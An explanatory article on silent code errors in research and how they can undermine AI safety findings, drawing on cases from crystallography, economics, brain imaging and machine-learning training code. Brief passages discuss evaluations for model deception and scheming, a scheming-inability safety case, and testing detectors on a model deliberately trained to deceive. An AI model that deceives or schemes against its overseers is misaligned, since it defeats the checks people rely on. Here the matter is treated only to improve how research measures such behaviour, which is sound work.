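# Silent implementation errors and the validity of AI safety research

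## What a silent implementation error is

A silent implementation error is a mistake in a computer program that produces a believable but wrong result without a crash or warning. Software engineers usually call it a "silent bug". *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines the term as wrong computation or behaviour "without apparent symptoms like crash, hang, or an error message", and collects 77 examples from Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. One of them cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 50% when the user saved the model and loaded it back.

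AI safety researchers study whether AI systems behave in dangerous or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Much of their evidence comes from experiments on language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and code runs every step of those experiments. Researchers can't observe a model's honesty directly, so they use a program to compute a percentage from hundreds or thousands of answers, most of which no person may ever have read. If that program contains a silent error, the percentage may reflect the error more than the model's honesty.

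### Crashes, flawed methods, bad data and chance

A crash is easy to tell apart from a silent error because the program stops. *torchtest2* (2026), which evaluates a tool for checking models before training, examined 28 reproduced bug reports from users of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. Thirteen raised an exception, meaning that the program halted with an error message, six were questions, and nine were silent. A crash delays the work, but it doesn't end up in a published result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the silent bugs it found in PyTorch had been there for more than three years.

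A flawed method is harder to distinguish from a silent implementation error, because it also gives plausible wrong numbers. Suppose a team rescales its data using the average of all its examples, including those set aside for the final test. Information about the test examples then leaks into training, and the test score comes out too high. If the team planned to do this, the code is correct and the method is flawed. If the team planned to average over only the training examples and the code included the rest by accident, that is a silent implementation error. The line of code may be identical in both cases and only the team's intention differs, so nobody can tell which fault occurred without a written description of the method. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, calls both kinds "methodology bugs", along with a published program that accepts a random seed from its user and then never uses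 it. This grouping makes sense for finding such faults automatically, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next, since a coding error calls for a corrected rerun and a flawed method calls for a new design.

Bad data means that the program correctly processes something false, such as a file of "harmful" prompts in which a fifth are harmless. Here too, the error is an implementation error if the code introduces it. For example, one of the silent bugs in the *torchtest2* collection read correct data from disk and then shuffled the inputs and labels independently, so that each example ended up with another example's label.

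Chance is the last of the four. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that some variation persists even at the setting that should remove the randomness. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that if four identical models each answered 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 8 percentage points. A larger sample reduces chance error but usually not a coding error. Reproduction, which means running the original code again on the original data, will repeat the wrong figure and make it look more reliable. Reimplementation, which means writing new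 code from the description of the method without copying the old code, might produce a different figure.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate physical systems met this problem decades ago and came to distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that code does what its developers say it does, and validation is checking that the method, correctly coded, measures or models what it should. Roache (1998), writing about fluid dynamics, described verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

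For a test that reports how often a model refuses harmful requests, verification means checking whether the program counts as refusals exactly those answers that fit the authors' definition of one. Validation means checking whether the resulting rate is any evidence about safety. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% on this test even if the code were correct.

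Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, call verification the first step of validation, because several errors can cancel one another and make a result look validated. In a safety study, a grading program might miss many refusals while the prompts provoke too many, so that the final rate matches what human reviewers expected. The match would disappear with the next set of prompts. Oberkampf and Trucano add that no one can prove a complex program free of errors, so checking only establishes something about the cases checked.

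*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, found that researchers tend to treat the code and the theory it implements as one thing. They run the code to test the theory and seldom to look for faults in the code. When the output is disappointing, they suspect the theory. The review mentions scientists who believed they needed new physics or a new algorithm and later found a small mistake in the program.

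### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires an independent way of knowing the correct output, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle can be an accountant's manual calculation. Research code often has no oracle, because people write it to find answers that nobody has yet. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) describes how a scientist who simulates an unfamiliar material and gets an unexpected value cannot tell from the value alone whether it reflects the material or a bug.

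Safety research is in the same position. Suppose an experiment finds that a certain kind of training makes a model deceive its users in 12% of conversations, but the correct figure is 3%. Researchers have no reference table to check the result against, so the 12% will look like a finding, and probably an interesting one.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues sorted silent bugs in neural-network libraries into nine kinds and concluded that eight of them lack a full general oracle, meaning a way to determine the correct output for any input. For those eight, a tester has to work out case by case what a function should return. Researchers therefore rely on partial oracles, which catch some errors without requiring the complete correct output.

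One check for silent errors is an invariant, a statement that must hold at every step if the code is correct. For instance, in a test of 100 prompts, the refusals, compliant answers and unreadable answers must add up to 100. Another is a differential test, in which a researcher runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs. This can miss mistakes that both versions share. Comparing results from a computer's main processor and its graphics chip would have missed 96% of the silent bugs that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found in PyTorch. Researchers can test a check with a planted error, a mistake they deliberately put into the code to see whether the check finds it.

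### The parts of a safety study

Most safety studies use several of the kinds of code described here, though few use all of them, and an error in an early stage carries into all the later ones.

The first part is the training code. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model uses to turn input text into output text. Training starts from some set of weights and improves it in small steps. At each step the code runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Finally it moves each weight the other way. In the simplest version the update is

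new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Researchers watch the loss curve, a plot of the loss over the course of training, and take a falling curve as a sign of health. It is a weak sign: in one configuration that *Plumbline* (2026) tested, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values while the loss looked normal.

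In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or an action, a program called the reward code scores it, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever that behaviour is. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer or action, so the reward code must also separate the reasoning from the answer and score the right part.

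Once a model exists, researchers test it with an evaluation harness, the code that runs the model on test tasks, grades it and records the results. When the model acts as an agent, using tools and taking many steps by itself, a program called a scaffold passes its commands to the tools and returns their output. The record of everything the agent did in one attempt is called a trajectory. The grading may be a simple search for certain words, or a second language model may act as judge. The International Network's guide warns that faults at this stage can affect results in ways "not immediately visible in aggregate statistics", so it tells testers to read the transcripts themselves.

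Statistical code then turns the table of scores into averages, margins of error and comparisons between models.

Some studies also use interpretability tools to examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a piece of text. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ from input to input. A researcher might search the activations for a pattern that appears when the model states something false, or alter them and watch how the output changes.

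Most of the silent errors in two collections were outside the model, even though the model is the complicated part. In the *torchtest2* results, a tool that inspects only the model could not have detected six of the nine silent PyTorch bugs, or 15 of 18 silent training errors from a second collection. Those errors were in the training loop, the data handling, the code that spreads work over many chips, or the underlying library. Both collections are small and cover training code more than anything else.

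### An invented example

In an invented example, a team wants to know how often a model refuses harmful requests, so it writes a script that sends the model 100 harmful prompts and checks each reply for signs of compliance. If the script finds them, it counts the reply as compliant. Otherwise, it counts the reply as a refusal. While the team was writing the script, every reply was clearly one or the other, so the rule worked.

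Then the team tests a new model whose replies often come in a different format or break off halfway. Of its 100 replies, 40 are refusals, 30 comply, and 30 cannot be parsed, meaning the script cannot extract a verdict from them. The "otherwise" branch also counts those 30 as refusals, so the script reports a refusal rate of (40 + 30) / 100, or 70%. Among the replies it could parse, the rate is 40 / 70, or 57%.

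The 57% estimate is fair only if the unreadable replies resemble the readable ones. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all 30 unreadable replies were garbled compliance, to 70%, if they were all garbled refusals. The script reported the top of that range, which is the figure most favorable to the model.

Nothing in the output reveals this. The script prints that it processed 100 prompts without errors and found a refusal rate of 70%, which is an unremarkable number. A different model that really refused 70 prompts and complied with 30 would produce the same printout. The usual 95% margin of error does not help either. For 70 out of 100, it runs from about 61% to 79%, which excludes 57%, because the formula accounts for random variation in the sample but assumes the counts are correct.

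Real evaluations can produce unreadable replies at rates as high as the thirty in a hundred of the invented case. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test in which models must choose between two options, reports the share of replies that named neither. It was below 5% for seven of the eight models and 44.51% for the eighth, so a script that worked on the first seven could still have failed on the last. Published work also differs in how it handles such replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts unreadable answers as wrong and explains why, so readers can dispute the choice. In the evaluation code behind *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a judge's output without the expected refusal phrase counted as a non-refusal, and because the code kept no separate record of parse failures, nobody can recover them now. That default would make a model look less inclined to refuse,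 the opposite of the effect in the invented case. The direction of the error depends on which category the code assigns by default.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a failure if it returns a value indistinguishable from a healthy one while the system is failing, and no other signal flags the problem. This term is broader than silent implementation error, since it also covers correct code that measures the wrong thing. Bajaj calls blindness "structural" when no available signal could expose the failure, and "incidental" when a suitable signal exists but nobody has set it up. The invented script's blindness is incidental, because one more printed line giving the number of unparsed replies would have exposed the failure.

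### Claims that something is absent

Safety researchers often report that they looked for something and did not find it, such as deception or the ability to help with a dangerous task. A broken test gives the same result. An agent whose tools fail to start will not complete the dangerous task, and a detector that reads the wrong part of the transcript will flag no deception. A claim that a model *can* do something usually comes with something to examine, such as a working program or a proof, but a negative result leaves much less to inspect.

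Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let *d* be the chance that a working test catches a dangerous model, and *b* the chance that the test is silently broken and catches nothing. A dangerous model then passes with probability

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 95%, the model goes undetected 5% of the time if there is no chance of breakage, and 14.5% of the time if that chance is 10%. Adding prompts or sharpening the questions can push *d* towards 100%, but the share of the time the model goes undetected never falls below *b*, the chance of breakage.

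Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that broken safety evaluations make models look safer by default. They list twelve defects in their own measuring instruments, six of which had this effect. Six out of twelve hardly establishes a default, and the defects all come from one team's work. The mechanism is a better argument, at least for tests that score a model as safe unless they find a problem, since a broken test may miss problems that exist.

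Developers already base important conclusions on such tests. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, based on the claim that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument relies almost exclusively on behavioural testing, whereas traditional safety engineering would combine several kinds of evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Both criticisms concern validation and would apply even if the code were correct. The code may also be broken, and reducing that risk takes different work, such as running the same code on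 a model that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive and checking whether it detects the deception.

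## How often code errors have overturned published results

Code errors have overturned published findings in structural biology, sociology and medicine, and have weakened others in economics and brain imaging. How often this happens is much less clear. Researchers have counted papers that contain coding errors, programs that disagree when given the same data, and retractions (formal withdrawals of published papers). People often quote one of these counts as the number of conclusions overturned by code errors, but none of them measures that. Individual cases are easier to establish, and they vary widely in how much of the original claim still held.

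### Protein structures built on a reversed sign

Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in California, became known for working out the shapes of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Crystallographers do this by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and measuring the spots that the scattered rays make. Many spots come in pairs of nearly equal strength, and one way of reconstructing the protein uses the small difference within each pair:

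difference = strength of spot (+) − strength of spot (−).

A data-conversion program in Chang's laboratory swapped the two measurements in every pair, which reversed the sign of the difference between them. Because a structure and its mirror image give opposite signs, the map of the protein came out as a mirror image.

The program that produced the protein structures Chang and colleagues retracted in 2006 gave no warning of an error, and its output still looked like a protein. In their retraction, they wrote that their fitting procedure had given reasonable scores to the wrong structures. Crystallographers rely on those scores much as machine-learning researchers rely on a falling loss curve. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* (Soergel, 2015) lists the case among wrong outputs that scientists easily accept at face value.

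The first of the structures came out in 2001, and the error went unnoticed until 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a quite different structure for a related protein. Chang then went back to the data and found the swap. The laboratory retracted five papers, three of them in *Science*, and said that the biological interpretations based on the structures were invalid too. The crystallographer Brian Matthews questioned whether reversed signs could fully explain what was wrong with the published models. The laboratory never made the program public, so outsiders have only its account of the error.

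### Files in the wrong order

Chemists often identify a new molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives a number called a chemical shift for each atom, depending on the atom's surroundings. To test a proposed structure, they calculate the shifts it ought to have and compare them with the measured ones. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, each with its own shifts, so the calculation averages over the shapes:

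average shift = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …,

where *s* is the shift for one shape and *w* is the share of the time that the molecule spends in it. The share depends on the energy of the shape.

Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts for this calculation in 2014. The scripts took energies from one group of files and shifts from another and matched them by list position, which works only if the computer lists both groups in the same order. Windows sorted the files by name, but Linux and some versions of macOS did not, so on those systems the scripts could match one shape's energy with another's shifts.

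In an invented example, a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 170 and 10% in a shape with a shift of 180. The correct average is 171. Swapping the weights gives 179, which does not look wrong. The real discrepancies that exposed the fault were much smaller, and so harder to notice.

Jayanti Bhandari Neupane and colleagues at the University of Hawaii found the fault in 2019, five years after the scripts were published. While studying compounds from a cyanobacterium, they ran the same files on different computers and got different answers. Only the operating system varied, so they had in effect run a differential test by accident.

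News reports said the bug might have affected hundreds of studies, but that figure is the number of papers that could have used the scripts. Chemists who ran them on Windows got correct values. On other systems, an altered shift would matter only if it changed which candidate structure fitted best. The discovery showed that published shifts could be wrong, but it did not establish how many published structures were wrong.

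### A brain-imaging bug and a larger statistical problem

Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. Researchers look for clusters of neighbouring cubes that seem active during a task. Noise also produces clusters, so they need to know how large a cluster must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. The program 3dClustSim, part of the AFNI software package, estimates this size by simulating images of pure noise and recording the largest cluster in each.

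For 15 years the brain-imaging program AFNI contained a bug that in effect shrank the image it searched. A large cluster is less likely to arise by chance in a smaller image, so the program set its threshold for cluster size too low, and researchers accepted some clusters they should have dismissed as noise. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson found the bug while testing AFNI and its two main competitors, SPM and FSL. The AFNI team fixed it in May 2015, and Eklund and colleagues published their results in 2016 as *Cluster failure*.

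Their test had a known correct answer, which research code usually lacks. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, so any task-related activity they found had to be false. A correct method would have found some in 5% of the analyses, but under some settings the rate was as high as 70%.

All three packages gave too many false positives, mainly because they assumed that noise stays similar over shorter distances in the brain than it really does. Popular accounts instead reported that a software bug had invalidated 40,000 brain studies. The bug could not have been the main cause, because SPM and FSL also gave too many false positives and did not contain it. In the terms used for simulations, the bug was a failure of verification and the wrong assumption was a failure of validation.

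The figure of 40,000 came from the paper's own summary and was roughly the size of the whole literature. A later correction changed the wording. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the settings with the worst problem, but did not claim that all of them were wrong, because a strong effect would also pass a stricter threshold.

### The spreadsheet behind a debt threshold

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in a 2010 paper that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, failed to reproduce the result for a course and obtained the original spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff. Herndon, Michael Ash and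 Robert Pollin published a critique in 2013, in which they found that these economies had grown by an average of 2.2% a year.

A coding error in the spreadsheet left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, because a formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44. Herndon, Ash and Pollin attributed only 0.3 points of the 2.3-percentage-point gap between the two averages to this error, and even that in combination with other problems. Many retellings, however, blame the coding error for the whole gap.

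Most of the gap came from two decisions about method. Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had. New Zealand shows how the two decisions worked together. Its economy had five years of high debt, with growth of 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9%, 10.8% and −7.6%, which average to 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff's data included only the last of these. Seven countries remained in the high-debt group, so that single bad year made up a seventh of the final result. Using all five years would have raised the average by

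(2.6 + 7.6) / 7 ≈ 1.5 percentage points,

about five times the effect of the spreadsheet slip.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the rest of their work, maintaining that high debt is associated with slower growth. The critics' own figures partly support this, since growth in the less indebted groups averaged 3% or more. The critique eliminated the sharp drop in growth at 90% debt, which politicians had quoted. Correcting the formula alone would have left most of that drop in place.

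### Couples who left a study

Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham reported in March 2015 that older couples were more likely to divorce after the wife fell ill, but not after the husband did. Newspapers covered the finding widely. By July, Karraker and Latham had retracted the paper because of an error in one line of code. The journal then published a corrected version, according to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers.

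The study surveyed couples repeatedly. For each survey, the faulty line recorded a divorce if the change in either spouse's marital status was "not equal to zero". olof, in *Today's Coding Horror*, prints the line next to its correction, which adds the condition that neither value is missing. Stata, the statistics program used, treats a missing value as different from zero, so when a couple dropped out of the study and their marital status became missing, the code recorded them as divorced. The refusal-counting script in the previous section's invented example had the same fault, because it assigned unknown outcomes to a default category.

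Other researchers found the mistake when they tried to reproduce the number of divorces and got far fewer. In the corrected analysis, the link between a wife's illness and divorce held only for heart problems.

Similar cases keep appearing in medicine. In 2024, a paper reporting that e-cigarettes were better than nicotine gum for quitting smoking was retracted exactly two months after publication. The researchers wrote that they had found "significant coding errors that are difficult to rectify", according to Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024). Retraction Watch also describes a study of long COVID in children that greatly understated the risk because of errors, and a Dutch study of attention whose result was reversed after a graduate student found a coding error. Shuey and Bernstein's *Coding Errors in Study of Alcohol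 Use and Obesity* (2026) discusses another case in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

In these fields, "coding" can mean programming or assigning numbers to categories, such as 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group, which a person may do by hand. A count of "coding errors" may therefore include mistakes that didn't involve a program.

### From a bug to a fallen conclusion

Three different quantities can answer the question of how often code errors spoil research: the share of papers whose code contains a bug, the share whose published numbers change when someone fixes it, and the share whose conclusion falls. Every paper in the last group belongs to the other two, so the shares can only shrink along the way:

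share with a fallen conclusion = share with a bug × share of those whose numbers change × share of those whose conclusion then falls.

Chang's structures passed through all three stages. A bug in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet changed the numbers but would not, on its own, have reversed their conclusion. Biologists use a table of scores called BLOSUM62 to judge how similar two proteins are. Soergel notes that errors in the table went unnoticed for 15 years. When Mark Styczynski and colleagues examined the errors in 2008, they found that the miscalculated table performed better in searches than a correctly calculated one.

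Famous cases can't be used to estimate how often code errors overturn published results, because people hear about the errors that somebody found and that made a difference. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose a set of papers or programs and check every one, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### How many papers contain an error

The best evidence comes from the social sciences. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised independent teams to examine 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. All were published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Each team used the authors' files to rerun the analysis, read the code and tried reasonable alternative analyses.

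The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting trivial obstacles such as a missing software package. The rate was 26% in economics and 16% in political science. The average of those two rates, weighted by the number of papers, is about 23%, so the overall figure is rounded. In some papers the code defined a variable wrongly or selected the wrong sample. The serious errors included large-scale duplication of observations, the wrong treatment label on many or all observations, and a statistical model different from the one the article described.

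Brodeur and colleagues consider 25% an underestimate. Reviewers may miss errors, and only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so nobody could check the data cleaning for most of them. However, the papers were not a random sample. Teams usually picked from a short list, although only 3.6% said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its main results.

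The same project found that outsiders could reproduce the published results in 85% of cases by running the authors' files. A rerun repeats any bug in the code, so the 85% doesn't measure how many papers had correct code.

The project's robustness figure measures how much results depend on choices of method, not bugs. When the teams made different but defensible choices, such as adding a control variable or dropping outliers, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The other 28% depended on choices like the weighting of New Zealand. Only three of the studies with significant results lost significance in every reanalysed estimate.

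Microsoft Excel automatically converts some gene names, such as SEPT1 and MARCH1, into dates. Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta searched the gene lists attached to nearly 3,600 genetics papers and found these errors in about one paper in five, according to Legally Sociable's *When software*. This is again the share of papers with an error, not the share whose results were overturned. A corrupted name in a supplementary list may have had no part in the paper's argument, or may have entered the list after the analysis was over. The problem was still common enough that the committee responsible for human gene names renamed the genes in 2020.

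### How often the numbers change

Brodeur and colleagues report 23 cases in which a team rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Three rewrites (13%) gave major differences from the published results, ten gave minor differences, and ten gave none worth recording. Results therefore differed in 13 of the 23 cases (57%).

Because the sample is only 23, a standard 95% interval for the rate of major differences is wide, running from about 3% to 34%. Two statistics programs may also give different results because their default settings differ, so the 57% is not a rate of bugs. The article gives no percentage for how many of the 110 conclusions were overturned by a coding error. Brodeur and colleagues write only that not all of the errors affected the conclusions.

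In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared software for seismic data processing, which turns echoes from underground into a picture of the rock. Several companies had independently written large packages in the same programming language, using the same or similar published mathematics. Hatton and Roberts ran nine of these packages on the same data with the same settings. According to abstracts reprinted in Wilson's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), the results disagreed by about an additional 1%, on average, for every 4,000 lines of code. The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start of the processing and to only one at the end. These differences remained after the researchers had reported obvious flaws to the developers, in an industry with better than average quality control.

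If the disagreement grew steadily with the amount of code, results that had passed through 40,000 lines would differ by about 10%. Whether that matters depends on how the results are used. A geologist looking for a thick layer of rock might reach the same conclusion from all nine pictures, but one looking for a subtle change might not. Hatton's rate is per line of code, and converting it into a share of wrong papers would require knowing how large an error would change each paper's conclusion.

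Hatton considered other explanations for the disagreement but attributed it to faulty software. That explanation may not hold in other fields. Mashkoor Malik and colleagues later compared five programs that process sonar echoes from the sea floor and found large differences. They traced some of these to different scientific assumptions, which can make programs disagree even when each works as its developers intended.

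A differential test can also understate the problem because it misses mistakes that the programs share. Hatton and Roberts found that the differences between programs were not random, and Wilson takes this to mean that separate teams tend to make similar mistakes.

In a companion study, Hatton used an automatic checker to examine several million lines of scientific code without running it. The checker looked at interfaces, where one part of a program passes data to another. About one interface in seven was inconsistent in Fortran programs, and one in 37 in C programs. For example, one side might send a different kind of number than the other expected. These faults could change a result, but the counts don't show how many did.

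### What retractions can and cannot show

A retraction is the closest thing to an official record that a conclusion has been overturned. In *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024) reviewed 884 retraction notices for clinical and related research published between 2011 and early 2020. They selected papers with problems in data or analysis and excluded gross misconduct. The notices described problems in acquiring data in 367 cases (42%) and problems in preparing or analysing data in 248 (28%); 31 described both. The other 300 gave different reasons or were too vague to classify, such as one that cited only "serious scientific errors".

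Most silent implementation errors would fall among the 248, a category that includes faulty merging of files and reversed labels for the treatment and control groups. The category also covers much else, such as a badly chosen statistical model, which is a flaw of method. Some code errors may be in the other group, because the review classed an incorrect extraction from a hospital database as an acquisition problem. The review therefore gives neither the number of retractions due to code nor a firm upper limit on it.

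*Opening the black box of article retractions* (Kovacs, Varga and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers whose papers the Retraction Watch database had labelled as retracted for data-management errors. These researchers knew details that the retraction notices left out. Of the 85 who described an error that could be classified, 16 named incorrect processing or analysis and 12 named a data coding error. Fewer than 5% of those contacted responded, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

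In the survey, another 120 respondents said that data-management errors had not caused their retraction at all, more than the 97 who accepted that label wholly or partly. Some may have been protecting their reputations, but the gap suggests that statistics based on the database's labels carry a large error. Baldridge and colleagues used the labels only to select papers and then had two people read each notice. Even so, the two readers reached only moderate agreement before discussion on whether a notice described a problem in acquiring data.

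Retractions are also an inconsistent measure of how much was wrong with a paper. In December 2023, researchers who had tested the diabetes drug metformin as a treatment for COVID-19 found what they called "small errors" in their analysis of the trial's main outcome. They immediately reran the analysis and asked for a correction, but the journal eventually retracted the paper instead (Retraction Watch, *Lancet journal retracts COVID-19 metformin paper nearly 2 years after authors request*). Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was never retracted, although everyone accepts that it contained an error.

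Retractions are very rare. Baldridge and colleagues cite an estimate that journals retracted about 0.02% of the papers in MEDLINE, the main index of medical research, from 2005 to 2009. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the papers they examined. The fields and years differ, so the exact ratio means little, but such a large gap could mean that most coding errors are harmless or that most harmful ones stay in the literature. Retraction statistics don't distinguish between these explanations, because they cover only errors that somebody found and acted on.

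### Soergel's calculation

With no direct measurement available, Soergel tried to work out the frequency of wrong results from the properties of code. The formula multiplies five factors:

errors affecting one run = lines of code × share of lines that run × errors per line × chance that an error meaningfully changes the result × chance that the wrong result looks plausible.

The last factor restricts the estimate to silent errors.

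Soergel first applied the formula to a typical medium-sized analysis in bioinformatics, where the scientist's script calls large existing libraries. Of 100,000 lines of code, 20,000 (20%) run. At 10 errors per 1,000 lines, these contain 200 errors. If 10% of them meaningfully change the result, 20 remain, and if 10% of those give a plausible answer, 2 remain. Soergel concluded that the chance of a wrong output is "effectively 100%". This is a little too strong even if the formula's assumptions hold, because an average of two such errors per run does not mean that every run has one. If errors occur independently, the chance of having none is *e*⁻², or about 14%, so the chance of a wrong output is about 86%.

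The second scenario is a short program that a careful scientist has tested thoroughly. It has 1,000 lines, all of which run, and one error per 1,000 lines, which Soergel regards as about the best that careful professional engineers achieve. The chance that the error matters is again 10%, but the chance that a wrong result looks plausible rises to 50%. This is because scientists who test by looking at the output remove the bugs that produce strange results, so the bugs that remain are disproportionately silent. Multiplying these factors gives a 5% chance of a wrong output.

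The two estimates, 5% and nearly 100%, depend heavily on factors that nobody has measured. Researchers can count lines, record which ones run and estimate errors per line. But Soergel admits that, for most programs, the chance that an error matters and the chance that its result looks plausible are unknown. If both chances were 1% instead of 10% in the bioinformatics scenario, the expected number of errors would fall from 2 to 0.02, and the chance of a wrong output from 86% to 2%.

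Soergel's reason for expecting high values is that software is brittle. In a laboratory a slightly wrong dose usually gives a slightly wrong result, but a misplaced sign or a column shifted by one row can turn a program's whole output into noise. Chang's structures fit this description. The rewrites that Brodeur and colleagues collected fit it less well, since ten of the 13 that differed from the published results differed only in minor ways. But those were finished papers from leading journals, and authors and referees had already had a chance to catch the wilder results, so the rewrites don't settle how brittle research code is in general.

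Soergel called the inputs "rank speculation" in the paper and, in answering its reviewers, conceded that the calculation gives no empirical rate of invalid results. It does establish that large analyses will often be wrong unless errors are very unlikely to matter or very unlikely to go unnoticed. Scientists who trust such an analysis are assuming that one of these conditions holds, usually without having checked.

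### What carries over to machine learning

Only the share of papers with a bug has a reasonably solid estimate, and that estimate applies to economics and political science. The evidence on how often bugs change reported numbers comes from 23 rewritten analyses and Hatton's nine seismic packages. The evidence on how often they overturn conclusions consists of individual cases and retraction records, which omit errors nobody found.

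None of these rates comes from machine learning or AI safety research. The previous section's counts of silent bugs in neural-network software are based on bug reports, so they do not give a share of papers either. The 25% figure cannot simply be applied to safety research, because the code can be very different. An economist's analysis may be a few hundred lines run on a fixed table of data, whereas a safety study may train a model, run it as an agent and grade its answers with a second model, using large libraries that change from month to month. In Soergel's formula, more lines of code mean more errors if the other factors stay the same. But rerunning everything on several models may also catch more of those errors.

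About a quarter of the papers by economists and political scientists contained a coding error, even though their journals required them to share their data and code and they knew that strangers might read it. Not every AI safety team works under such a requirement.

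## Training code: why a falling loss curve says little about correctness

Many safety studies train a model before testing it, for example to give it a dangerous habit on purpose or to see whether further training removes one. Researchers judge these training runs largely by their loss curves. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, lowers whatever loss the code computes, even if it isn't the one the researchers intended.

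The arithmetic of a single step shows why. When the code moves every weight a little against its gradient, the loss changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ −learning rate × (sum of the squared gradients),

which is never positive. This holds for any smooth loss if the learning rate is small enough, including a loss that somebody typed wrongly.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* whose best value is 3. The researchers mean to minimise (*w* − 3)², but a typo changes it to (*w* + 3)². If *w* starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the correct program prints the losses 9, 5.76, 3.69 and 2.36. The faulty program prints the same losses, but its weight is moving towards −3, where the intended loss is 36, four times its value before training.

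The loss curve can look normal even when a bug in the training code changes the objective, weakens learning without stopping it, exposes the answers to the model, or damages something the loss does not measure. In reinforcement learning, a mistake in the reward code also changes the objective.

### A changed objective

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss for a token is large if the model gave that token a low probability, and training code normally averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. When a batch is too big for the memory of the graphics chips (GPUs), the code splits it into smaller batches, adds up their gradients and only then updates the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

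In October 2024 the developers of Unsloth, a library for adapting language models to new data, reported that widely used training code did not give the same result. One of the affected libraries was Transformers, from the company Hugging Face. The code averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the averages. Take a small batch of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another of 90 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0. Weighting by tokens gives

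(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 4.0) / 100 = 3.8,

but averaging the two means gives

(2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0.

The same weights go into the gradient, which is a bigger problem than the misleading printout. In the correct average, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the faulty one, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short batch and 1/180 in the long batch, so a token in the short batch counts nine times as much. If the short batch held a brief refusal and the long one a helpful answer, training would push the model towards refusal more strongly than the researchers intended, while the loss fell as usual. A study of whether safety training makes models overcautious would then partly measure the effect of the bug.

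Giving every answer equal weight regardless of length would be a choice of method, but here the weights depended on how the answers happened to be grouped, which nobody had chosen.

The usual code for gradient accumulation divides each small batch's loss by the number of small batches, as in the example in *Gradient utilities*, the Kempner Institute's documentation of a training library. If that loss is a mean over tokens, the division is correct only when all the small batches contain the same number of tokens. Developers who train a model from scratch usually cut their text into pieces of equal length, so they meet this condition automatically. Most safety experiments that train a language model use fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which often involves conversations of very different lengths.

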